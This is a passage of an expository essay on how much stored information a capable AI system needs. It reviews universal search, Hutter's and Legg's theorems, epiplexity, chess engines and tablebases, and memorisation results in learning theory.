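This can take little storage. Suppose one bit marks a code as a reference and another 19 bits identify the stored program. These codes can refer to about half a million programs. Even if the programs are 100 bits each and have nothing in common, the library takes up only 6.6 megabytes, and it speeds up the search for any one of them by a factor of about 10²⁴. The marker makes every program outside the library one bit longer, so finding it takes twice as long. A gigabyte of Hellman's tables speeds up password cracking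 only ten-thousandfold. The library does better because it holds methods, and one method can serve any number of inputs. It does not help with a problem whose solution is unrelated to its contents.

Researchers have tried speeding up universal search with stored structure on a small scale. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version that reuses its earlier solutions. It solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 30 disks, which takes over a billion moves. Reuse made the search about a thousand times faster, equivalent to shortening the program it had to find by ten bits. In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber gave short codes to programs made from a few powerful, domain-specific instructions. They report that this reduced the slowdown enough to make the method useful in practice. In that case, people supplied the stored structure by choosing the instructions.

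Levin doubts that the constant has to be large. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, an essay based on a 2021 talk, he points out that human brains evolved for "jumping in trees" and yet people prove deep theorems. He infers that we must have efficient and fairly universal guessing methods built in. Each bit that a programming language wastes doubles the search time, so such a brain would need a language that wastes very few. He thinks our broad agreement on what is neat and what is cumbersome is a sign that we have such a language, but he calls this "just a feeling". His example also fits Solomonoff's explanation, because mathematicians who prove deep theorems have spent decades acquiring methods, and Levin describes these achievements as the work of many minds absorbed in a huge number of papers. It is hard to tell how much of their efficiency is innate and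 how much comes from that store.

### A factor of five

Universal search needs a quick way to check answers. Marcus Hutter found a method that doesn't, and that also replaces the huge multiplier with a factor of five. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts from any program that computes the right answers, however slowly, or from a formal specification of them. His algorithm then divides its time among three jobs:

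- A tenth of the time goes on generating all possible proofs in order of length. Whenever a proof establishes that some program p gives the same answers as the original within t_p(x) steps, the algorithm adds p and its time limit to a list.
- Another tenth goes on calculating those time limits for the input x.
- The remaining eight tenths go on running whichever listed program has the lowest limit so far. The algorithm restarts it with twice as many steps each time and switches when a better program appears.

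For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (the time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p.

The constants d_p and c_p don't depend on the input, but c_p is roughly 40 × 2^(L + 1) × L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. Even for a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, which is very short for a formal proof, c_p would be about 10³⁰⁹ steps.

Hutter used matrix multiplication as an example. He pointed out that if anyone ever found a much faster method, his algorithm would already match it to within a factor of five. OpenAI's method from 2026 takes about n^2.25 steps. Hutter's algorithm, given only the school method, has therefore been able to multiply matrices almost as fast since 2002, but only matrices far larger than any computer could hold.

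Hutter also proved that one program can be both nearly the fastest and nearly the shortest for its task. It combines the shortest program that provably computes the right answers with his search procedure, which adds a fixed number of bits. Longer programs then save "at most a finite number of computation steps". Large stored tables can still make a program faster, because the savings from a lookup table are finite too. The 64-bit multiplication table saves steps on 2¹²⁸ pairs of numbers, and all of these savings count as a constant in the theorem. Any real AI system answers a finite number of questions of limited length, so the theorem leaves out the savings that stored tables provide. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay about misuses of complexity theory, makes the similar point that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps understand human civilisation, but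 the understanding would end up in the notebooks.

The size of a stored result doesn't depend on how much computation it took to find. Hutter notes that if the algorithm keeps its list of proved programs between questions, it spends the time c_p only once. It then holds a fast program that might be a few thousand bits long and that took more than 10³⁰⁰ steps to find. As the speed claim requires, this result is stored purely for speed, but it is tiny and possibly quite readable.

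Hutter's compact combined program always gives the right answer, but nobody can prove this within the proof system that the program searches. Such a proof would establish that the system is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

Hutter's restriction to provable programs is also necessary. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no fastest program. For one such function, given any program that computes it, another program takes at most the logarithm of the first one's running time on all but finitely many inputs. That program can be improved on in the same way, and so on forever. The programs in this sequence keep getting longer, and no algorithm can list them. For these functions, longer programs can keep getting faster without limit, even on very large inputs. But Blum constructed the functions to have this property,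 and his theorem gives no reason to think that language or planning has it.

This can't happen with search problems, because no program beats universal search by more than a constant factor. Levin asks whether that constant can be small, or whether for every algorithm that solves a general search problem there is another that is ten times faster on infinitely many inputs. The question is open. He also recalls that Andrey Kolmogorov once challenged mathematicians to show that multiplication takes about n² steps, and that Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method.

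### Legg's theorem and the word "every"

The essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* used a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg to argue that a powerful mind must be complex. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considers programs that read a sequence of bits and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, with no limit on the time, memory or data it uses. Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence generated by programs of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long.

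For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. The predictor is therefore wrong about every bit. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so it is hardly longer than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must be more complex than n, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least about n.

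Legg also described a predictor of almost exactly this length. It runs all programs of up to n bits and bases its predictions on one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some programs get stuck and never produce more output, so the predictor stores the number of programs that keep producing output forever, which lets it avoid waiting for the others. This number takes up nearly all of the predictor's n bits. If n is eight billion, the predictor is a gigabyte long and holds no facts about physics, history or anything else people would call knowledge. The gigabyte is incompressible, as the theorem requires, but its contents are very different from what people expect to find in a language model.

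The theorem requires the predictor to learn every sequence up to the limit, including some that are extremely hard to compute. Legg proved that one small, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate, for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n + 1) steps and uses the first one that matches them. A sequence it cannot learn must exceed this time limit for infinitely many n. If it did so at n = 300, generating the first 300 bits would take more than 10⁹⁰ steps. Legg adds that the same result holds with a limit of 2^(2ⁿ). No process that could fit in the observable universe would produce such data, so the theorem gives no reason for a predictor of real data to be large when computing time is unlimited.

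A version of the theorem that counts time is more relevant. Flipping a guess takes almost no time, so generating the sequence that defeats a predictor takes hardly longer per bit than the predictor takes to guess. Legg says his result carries over to measures of complexity that include running time. So if a predictor learns every sequence generated by programs of up to n bits within some time limit per bit, either the predictor is itself about n bits long, or some of its guesses take about as long as that limit or longer. A short predictor this general can't be much faster than all the processes it predicts.

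The theorem supports the speed claim only for worst cases. An opponent who has a copy of the predictor, and so knows what it will guess, constructs the sequence that defeats it. Weather, prose and computer code don't arise that way, so the theorem is weak evidence that a system needs a large store to predict them, and no evidence that the store would look like noise.

Legg also concluded that beyond some level of complexity, which he estimates at around 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even if it does. If such a proof existed, a very short program could search for it and output the predictor it describes. The predictor would then have a short description, which is impossible because a predictor that general must be complex. This limit applies to proofs of one extremely general ability and doesn't rule out proving something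 more specific about a large program, such as that it never deletes a file.

### How much speed a bit of learning buys

Solomonoff's library suggests that the value of experience can be measured in time saved. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto, two researchers at Amazon, develop this idea for language models that write out their reasoning. They consider tasks with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed answer is right. Examples are proving theorems with a proof checker and writing code that must pass tests. A solver with a verifier always succeeds in the end, so learning can improve only its speed.

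Let h be a chain of reasoning that leads to a correct answer, T(h) its length and ν(h) the probability that the model produces it. Achille and Soatto define the model's "proper time" for finding h as T(h)/ν(h). They divide by ν(h) because a lucky guess shortens a search without making it more efficient. A machine looking for an n-bit password can guess the first k bits and try every possibility for the rest, which makes a successful run 2^k times shorter but also 2^k times rarer. A search method that keeps many partial chains open and always extends the one with the smallest ratio of length to probability finds h after at most about twice the proper time.

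A probability of 2^(−ℓ) corresponds to a code of ℓ bits, so this is Levin's bound again, with a chain of reasoning in place of a program. Suppose that a solution takes 50 steps and an untrained model gives each correct step a probability of one in four. The whole chain then has a probability of 2^(−100). If training on data D raises the probability of each step to three in four, the whole chain has a probability of about one in 1.8 million. The number of bits saved is the information that the training data share with the solution, and

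log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D).

Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this follows from their definitions by simple algebra. The substantive result is their guarantee about the search method, which has practical uses. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, used a language model's probabilities to guide the same kind of search. With a fixed number of calls to the model, their method was at least as accurate as other search methods for four models on block-stacking, logic and sorting tasks.

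The equation also applies to information in a prompt or in a document that the model looks up. Ten well-chosen bits in a prompt can make a search about a thousand times faster. The equation therefore implies that a fast solver needs relevant information, but it does not determine whether that information has to be in the weights. A later section describes experiments that address this question more directly by trading model size against the length of reasoning.

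### How much memory the theory requires

The log of the speed-up is at most K(q), the description length of the process q that generates the tasks. This assumes that q generates the training examples and the new task independently of each other. The examples can then help with the new task only by providing information about q, and they can't provide more than q's complete description. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning is most useful when the source of the tasks is complex. If tasks came from Solomonoff's distribution, which can be defined in a few lines of mathematics, experience would almost never help. The probability that n past examples share more than k bits with a new solution would be at most a constant times n/2^k.

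To predict how speed depends on memory, they assume that real data follows Hilberg's law, which holds that two successive stretches of text, each n tokens long, share an amount of information proportional to n^β. They take β to be about 0.8 for natural language. A simple model called the Santa Fe process behaves this way. It begins with an endless list of coin flips, each representing a fact about the world. Every sentence mentions one fact and its value. Fact number k appears with probability proportional to k^(−1/β), so a few facts are very common and most are rare. A reader who has seen n sentences has met about n^β different facts.

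If memory can hold only M bits and the solver stores the most useful facts, the result is

log₂(speed-up) = T^β − T/M^(1/β − 1).

The first term is the gain with unlimited memory, and the second is the solver's loss from having too little memory. For a chain of 10,000 tokens, with β = 0.8 and every unknown constant set to one, the loss is as follows.

| Stored information | Bits of speed-up lost | Slowdown compared with unlimited memory |
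|---|---|---|
| 12.5 megabytes | 100 | 10³⁰ |
| 1.25 gigabytes | 32 | 3 billion |
| 125 gigabytes | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,250 terabytes | 1 | 2 |

The constants could shift these figures a long way, but a chain ten times as long still needs ten thousand times as much memory to keep the loss the same. If the law holds, a compact solver could compete on short problems but would fall far behind on long ones. A system that learns as it goes needs more memory by a constant factor, because it has to keep facts it hasn't yet found useful.

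Achille and Soatto's related estimate for training data contains a mistake. Their formula makes the number of training tokens grow as L^(1/(1 − β)), where L is the length of the longest chain. With β = 0.8 that is L^5, but they write L^1.25 and conclude that chains of 10,000 tokens need about 100,000 training tokens. The formula gives 10²⁰ tokens. With 10¹³ tokens, the search would still be about a million times slower than the limit. Their 2026 journal version repeats the error, though they say that their figure is much too low for a model trained from scratch.

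The assumptions limit what the memory law can support. The Santa Fe process is defined with incompressible coin flips, so it cannot test the incompressibility claim. It cannot test the facts claim either, because no solver could derive a coin flip, and an untrained one can only guess it and check the guess with the verifier. Hilberg's law is an observation about text, but measuring it exactly would require the shortest program for each text, which no algorithm can find in general. Practical compression programs miss some patterns, so they may count material as new that a short program could have generated. The speed-up also grows without limit only if the law continues to hold however long the text gets, which no finite sample can establish.

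### When a faster computer needs to learn less

If more stored information makes a solver faster, a solver with more time should need less information. Suppose an untrained solver would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps on some task. To finish in 2²⁰ steps, it needs at least 80 bits of relevant information from training. With 2⁶⁰ steps it needs at least 40, and with 2¹⁰⁰ it needs none. Achille and Soatto call a system at that extreme a savant, because it gets every answer right by brute force, without insight. They warn that rising benchmark scores could partly reflect brute force, and they recommend training models with a penalty for time. Their result establishes only that a solver with unlimited time doesn't need to learn. Whether training would produce a savant depends on the training method, and for most hard problems the time required is far beyond any real computer.

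Their practical argument comes closer to the speed claim. An animal that knew the correct laws of physics might not be able to apply them in time to survive, so it may do better to remember roughly how fast a feather falls, even though the rule fails in a vacuum. A language model might need thousands of tokens to work through a fast Fourier transform, a standard method of splitting a signal into frequencies, whereas a built-in circuit or an external tool could do it in one step. They expect the need for speed to lead to systems with many such specialised operations, and they think simplicity mainly helps people who want to analyse a system. But a Fourier transform routine is short and well understood, so adding a thousand routines like it would make a system larger without necessarily making any part harder to read.

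The theory can't settle how much a system gains by storing results of this kind, because it leaves out the time needed to calculate the model's probabilities. The upper bound K(q) also assumes that the solver starts as an ideal compressor, which gives a high probability to any answer with a short description. No real solver starts that way. If a task's answer is always the first million binary digits of π, an untrained solver that guesses each digit at random would need about 2^1,000,000 attempts, while one that has memorised the digits needs one. The base-2 log of the speed-up is about a million, far more than the length in bits of a program that generates π. For real solvers, then, a simple source doesn't limit the benefit of learning in the way the theorem suggests. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, gained enormously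 from training. A recent measure called epiplexity is meant to measure what a learner with limited time can gain in such cases.

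## Why do short rules give rise to large learned systems?

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, begins with the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. To choose a move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations, concentrating on moves the network rates highly. This search usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities match the search results more closely and its predictions match the game results more closely. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

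AlphaZero trained for nine hours on about 5,000 specialised chips by playing 44 million games against itself. It was then stronger than Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, winning 155 games of a 1,000-game match and losing six. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, although each of AlphaZero's evaluations took far more arithmetic.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask where the information in such a network comes from. The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is also short, but the finished network has tens of millions of weights. It was given no human games, so everything useful in those weights follows from the rules. This makes chess a good test of the speed claim, because the facts claim does not apply.

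### Why the usual measures find almost nothing

In Claude Shannon's theory, the less likely an outcome is, the more information it carries. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a certain outcome carries none. AlphaZero's training is a fixed computation apart from its random choices, and a program can generate all of those from a short starting number, called a seed. An observer who knows the program and can run it is uncertain only about the seed, so if the seed is 64 bits long, the trained network gives that observer at most 64 bits of new information.

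Description length gives nearly the same answer. The rules, the training algorithm and the seed together form a short program that outputs every weight. In principle, then, perhaps tens of kilobytes can describe tens of millions of weights.

But that description can't be used to play chess directly. Running it takes tens of thousands of chip-hours, and the weights it produces take up as much memory as before. The incompressibility claim is about short programs that do the stored memory's job at the same speed, not short programs that generate it.

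### Structure that a learner with limited time can find

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", that includes a time limit. They consider every program P that can calculate the probability of some data X, and produce samples like it, within T steps. Each program gives a way to record the data in two parts: the program itself, which takes |P| bits, and the details it fails to predict, which take log₂(1/P(X)) bits. The best program P* is the one that minimises the average total,

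|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), which measures how much of X still looks random to an observer with time limit T.

A string of coin flips has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can state that every string is equally likely. An alternating string of zeros and ones has little of either. The observer's time limit matters for a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long string that looks random. If the generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a gigabyte, the output has a Shannon entropy of 256 bits and a description length only slightly greater. Finzi and colleagues proved that if the generator is secure, the output has nearly eight billion bits of entropy for an observer with a realistic amount of time, and almost nothing that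 observer can learn.

### Measuring it from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method uses the loss, which is the average number of bits needed to encode the next token using the network's predictions. Anyone with the same initial network can rebuild the trained one from the training data, so a compressed copy of the data also describes the network. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the same data with the trained network leaves an estimate for the network alone. This estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final value. If the loss falls steadily from eight bits per token to three over a million tokens, the area is 2.5 million bits, or about 310 kilobytes. With random data the loss never falls, and with very simple data it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both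 cases.

The loss-curve estimate is only a heuristic, because the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound. A more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student network on samples that the student generates. At each step a teacher network picks one of these samples, and the code records only that choice. When the two networks make nearly the same predictions, this takes very few bits. Anyone with the code can repeat the choices and rebuild the student without the teacher. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger than the requential one, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

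Finzi and colleagues also derive a formula for datasets on which loss falls in a regular way as training data increase. With the constants they use for language models, the formula gives about 11 gigabytes of learnable structure and 330 gigabytes of unpredictable detail for a trillion tokens of text, even with an arbitrarily large network. For a trillion tokens of small images, it gives only about 0.6 gigabytes of structure. These figures come from the simpler method, so they may be several times too high.

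*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) applied the rigorous method to language models whose size and training data make the best use of a given amount of computation. The code took about one bit per weight, while the best methods of rounding the weights need up to four. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones had much shorter codes. A network can therefore take up far more memory than the amount of information it has learned. The code does not make the model smaller, though, because recovering the network means repeating its training, and the result is as large as the original.

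### What networks learn from a one-byte rule

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so eight bits specify the whole rule.

The researchers trained networks of many sizes to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Rule 15 produces a regular pattern, which the networks quickly learned to predict perfectly and needed little structure to do so. They made no progress with rule 30, so its output had maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 produces patterns that move along the row and collide in regular ways, which a network can learn to recognise. With this rule, the loss kept falling during training and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three generators are equally short,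 so a generator's length is a poor guide to how much a learner can gain from its output.

Another experiment used rule 54 to test whether extra time could replace this learned structure. One group of networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead directly. The other predicted every fourth row along the way, much as a language model can write out intermediate reasoning. With little computation, direct prediction gave the shorter total code, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly.

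This is the clearest experimental case of a large learned program being replaced by a compact one once there was enough time. But the step-by-step networks also had the intermediate rows in their training data, which made the short rule easier to find. With two, four or eight stages instead of sixteen, step-by-step prediction had no advantage. Finzi and colleagues regard the case as unusual, and expect that more computation will normally reveal more structure in natural data.

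### When prediction is harder than generation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that a model that predicts the murderer's name in a detective novel must have worked out who did it. The novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader has to infer the murderer from them. Finzi and colleagues built two artificial versions of this problem.

In one experiment, a program ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, and the researchers hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. The network had to consider which hidden values fitted the output it had seen so far. As the number of hidden cells increased, the training needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially, and the estimated epiplexity also rose.

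In the other, a table with eight rows gave the probabilities of the next symbol after each of eight symbols. The generating program used the table to produce sequences of 512 symbols. If the network was given the whole table, it only had to look up the right row. If it was given none of the rows, it had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence. Epiplexity was highest when the network was given only some of the rows and had to do both. The generating program never estimates anything, so the network had learned a method that the program did not contain.

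Experiments on real chess games gave a similar result. The researchers trained some networks on records that listed the moves before the final position, and others on records that put the final position first. Working out the position from the moves only requires tracking the pieces, while inferring the moves from the position takes more understanding of the game. Putting the position first led to higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had learned from this format were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving puzzles.

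### What the theorems leave open

These results suggest that a predictor with limited time can need a longer program than the one that generated its data. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer, even if the predictor has more time than the generator. They have not proved this in general or for the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton known for its moving patterns.

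The researchers proved that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a terabyte of data, that logarithm is only about 43. The proven growth is far slower than the growth they estimate for text. The proof does not identify any such data, and it assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The experiments measure only the best programs found by training one kind of network, so they can't rule out a shorter program that runs just as fast. The estimates therefore support the speed claim much better than the incompressibility claim.

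How much a learner must learn also depends on what it already has. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, points out that giving a learner a simulator's source code can collapse the epiplexity of the simulator's output. The source code helps only a learner with enough time to run it. AlphaZero had the complete rules of chess from the start, but it could not play out every possible game.

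### Chess from the rules alone

A short program could play perfect chess by minimax search. It would follow every line of play to the end, then work backwards, assuming each side always chooses its best move. In 1950 Shannon estimated that chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible games of typical length. A machine that examined one every microsecond would take more than 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move.

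Stopping the search early makes it practical, but the program then needs a way to judge unfinished games. A rough method takes little storage. The hobby chess program 4ku fits in 4,096 bytes, including the numbers it uses to judge positions, and plays at grandmaster strength or better on an ordinary computer.

The strongest programs store much more. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 Elo ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero. Both combine search with a trained network. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent, and one rated 400 points above can expect about 91 per cent.

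No theorem shows that play at this level needs a large store. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed for perfect play on an n × n board grows exponentially with n, but people play on a board of fixed size and don't need to play perfectly.

### Chess from a complete table

Chess endgame tablebases give the correct result of every position with few pieces left. A program builds one by starting from every checkmate and working backwards, marking the positions from which one side can force a win. The standard set, Syzygy, takes up about one gigabyte for positions with up to five pieces (counting the kings), 150 gigabytes for six and 18.4 terabytes for seven.

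The seven-piece set covers about 424 trillion positions, so it uses about a third of a bit per position. It is this compact partly because it leaves out values that a short search can recover, such as those of many positions where the best move is a capture. Even at that rate, a table of all of the roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions would need about 2 × 10⁴³ bytes.

The seven-piece tables are far larger than AlphaZero's network, yet they follow from the same few hundred bytes of rules. Anyone can check an entry against the entries for the positions one move later. For example, a winning position must have at least one move that leaves the opponent in a lost position.

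### Chess from a network without search

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind tested how much of a search program's skill a network could store. They had the program Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in the positions from ten million human games. This produced about 15 billion evaluations and took the equivalent of 24 years on one processor. They then trained networks of up to 270 million weights to predict the evaluations. The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, without looking ahead beyond the position after each legal move.

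That rating should be treated with caution because, as *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes, it is about 600 points higher than the one the network earned against other programs. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used the lower rating as a fixed reference point when they compared the DeepMind networks with their own, which had learned from games that Leela played with search.

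| Network | Weights | Operations per move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, small | 9 million | 14 billion | 2044 | 86.2% |
| DeepMind, medium | 136 million | 215 billion | 2257 | 92.7% |
| DeepMind, large | 270 million | 427 billion | 2299 | 94.2% |
| Chessformer, evaluating once | 191 million | 7.6 billion | 2374 | 93.5% |
| Chessformer, evaluating every move | 191 million | 152 billion | 2466 | 97.2% |

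The large DeepMind network has thirty times as many weights as the small one and is 255 points stronger. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the same networks against Stockfish and found that the large and small ones were only about 100 points apart and that the medium one was the strongest.

Chessformer plays better than the large DeepMind network while using about a fifty-sixth of the computation. Its training data were different, so its design may not explain the whole difference. In a controlled comparison of much smaller networks, however, a way of representing how pieces move across the board gave the same strength with about 60 per cent of the weights and computation. Monroe and colleagues also trained a network of five million weights to predict human moves. It was right 55.4 per cent of the time, compared with 55.7 per cent for an earlier network with 355 million weights. These results are good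 evidence that a trained network can be far larger than its task requires.

### Does a simple source limit the speed-up?

All this is consistent with Achille and Soatto's theorem, which caps the logarithm of the speed-up from learning at the description length of the data's source. Three hundred bytes of rules are 2,400 bits, so the cap allows a speed-up of at least 2²⁴⁰⁰. Reducing Shannon's 10¹²⁰ games to one would be a speed-up of only about 2⁴⁰⁰.

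The chess results undercut the conclusion that learning helps most when the source is complex. The theorem assumes an ideal compressor and leaves out the time needed to run short programs. A real learner has to run them, and in chess that is nearly all of the work. The cap also applies to bits of speed-up, not bits of storage. The seven-piece tablebases, for example, hold about 150 trillion bits, all from one simple source.

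### Exchanging training for search

A player can also use the same stored weights with different amounts of search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network that was rated 1,658 when it played its first choice and 3,251 when it used 100,000 search steps per move, which took under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network trained to imitate it reached 2,873 with 100,000 steps, about 240 points below the original with 10,000, so ten times as much search did not make up for the loss of stored structure.

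Andy Jones measured this trade-off more systematically in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained AlphaZero-style players of many sizes at Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of pieces. On boards up to nine cells wide, a player given ten times as much computation in training needed only about a fifteenth as much during play to be equally strong. A player that needed 1,500 units of search per move would need about 100 after ten times the training, and about seven after a hundred times. The trade-off ends when the player evaluates the network only once per move.

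This is amortisation with a measured rate, and it reduces total computation only if the player makes enough moves for the savings in search to exceed the computation used in training. Jones measured computation, not storage. Longer training can improve a network without making it larger, so his rate does not show how much storage each reduction in search requires. His results also come from small boards on which some of his players reached perfect play, and the rate may differ for language or scientific research.

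### A compact learner and what it grows into

Nielsen's comparison of the genome with the brain is a similar case, since about 750 megabytes of DNA is too little to list the brain's connections. The genome is also an incomplete recipe, because it works only inside a living cell that already contains the machinery to read it. Unlike AlphaZero, a child also learns facts that can't be worked out by thinking alone, so we can't tell from the brain's size how much of what it stores is there for speed.

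If someone discovered the simple core of intelligence that Byrnes expects, its source code might be as short as AlphaZero's. The system would probably still store a lot of what it learned, because working everything out afresh would take too long. The amount would depend on how much time it had for each answer and how well its design suited the task, as the results for rule 54 and Chessformer show. A small learning algorithm would be easier to inspect than today's trained networks, but inspecting it would not reveal what the system had learned.

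Rerunning AlphaZero's training program from the same seed, on hardware that repeats every step exactly, would show that the program produced its weights, but not that the network evaluates positions correctly. For chess positions with up to seven pieces, anyone can check its evaluations against the known results in a tablebase. For nearly all other positions, nobody knows the correct result, and looking a few moves further ahead usually produces only more of the network's own estimates.

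## How much must a system simply remember?

Everything a chess player needs follows from a page of rules, but most of what people ask AI systems about can't be derived this way. No rule gives a particular person's date of birth. Two centuries contain about 73,000 days, so picking one takes about 16 bits. Reasoning can reduce this a little. Someone who ran in the 1984 Olympics was probably born within a certain span of twenty years, which leaves about 13 bits that have to come from a record. The meanings of rare words must also be stored. A reader with perfect English grammar still can't work out that "ullage" means the empty space at the top of a cask.

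Such examples make it seem obvious that a capable system must remember some facts, but they don't show how many it needs or how much memory those facts take up.

### Why a learner has to keep single examples

Image classifiers often fit 95 to 100 per cent of their training examples, including mislabelled ones, even when they get only 50 to 80 per cent of new images right. Textbooks used to advise against fitting every oddity in the training data, because a model that does so has probably learned noise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explained why fitting the training data this closely can be the best strategy.

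The argument assumes that data fall into many kinds, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few kinds are common and many are rare. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each kind is, and for many kinds it can't predict the right label until it has seen an example.

In one of Feldman's cases, a learner has 10,000 training examples. Half of all data come from 5,000 uncommon kinds, each making up one case in 10,000. The other half come from 50 million extremely rare kinds, each making up one case in 100 million. About 1,840 of the uncommon kinds will appear in the training data exactly once, and so will about 5,000 of the extremely rare ones. The uncommon kinds are worth remembering because they will come up again, while the extremely rare ones are almost useless to remember. But a learner that has seen each of them once can't tell which is which. If it discards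 them all, it will have to guess on 18 per cent of future cases, which it could otherwise have got right. It can avoid this by keeping them all, but then nearly three-quarters of what it keeps is wasted.

Feldman proved that for any learner,

error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (number of single examples it gets wrong),

where a single example is the only one of its kind in the training data, and τ₁ is the average frequency of kinds that appear exactly once. The cost depends on the shape of the tail. Under Zipf's law, the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds, 50,000 examples and ten possible labels, about 17 per cent of the examples are single. Ignoring them adds about seven percentage points to a best achievable error of about 15 per cent. If no kinds have a frequency near one in 50,000, the cost almost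 disappears.

Experiments support the theory. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model gets it right after training on it but probably would not have otherwise. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found many such labels in standard image collections, and models trained without those examples were significantly less accurate. Privacy-protecting training, which limits the influence of any one example, also lowers accuracy. In a comparison that Feldman cites, it reduced accuracy at reading house numbers from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent. This evidence is less direct because these methods also disturb the rest of training.

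The theorem does not require much storage. The Zipf case has about 8,500 single examples, and choosing among ten labels takes 3.3 bits, so all their labels fit in 3.5 kilobytes. The argument also applies only to labels that the learner can't infer from other examples, so a better learner might have fewer to memorise.

### Remembering details that turn out not to matter

Some tasks require a learner to keep much more than each example's label. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020), Brown, Bun and colleagues studied a task in which each example is a list of yes-or-no features. Each category fixes a few features and leaves the rest to chance.

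Suppose there are 10,000 features and 1,000 categories, and the learner has seen one example of each category. With the settings used in the proof, a category fixes about 350 features, but the learner can't tell which ones from a single example. A new member of the category will match the stored example on about 5,170 features, while an unrelated example will match it on about 5,000, give or take 50. That difference is just large enough for the learner to pick the right category out of 1,000, and only if it compares most of the features. It therefore has to keep most of each example's 10,000 bits, although more than nine-tenths of them are irrelevant to the category.

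In general, a nearly optimal learner with n examples of d bits each has to retain a fixed fraction of all nd bits. Brown and colleagues proved the same for a simplified version of text prediction, in which each source has its own random string and the learner sees the beginning of it. Since the learner can be tested on the next symbol at any point, it has to keep almost all of what it saw. Brown and colleagues also trained small networks on the category task, and an attacker who could only query the networks recovered over 97 per cent of the bits in the single examples.

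But the learner needs this much memory because it has too few examples. With many examples of each category, it can identify which features never vary. It then needs to store only about twenty of them, because an unrelated example matches all twenty about one time in a million. Each feature takes about 14 bits to record, so each category needs roughly 300 bits instead of 10,000. A model can therefore be large because it had too little training data, and a much smaller one can be just as accurate and fast.

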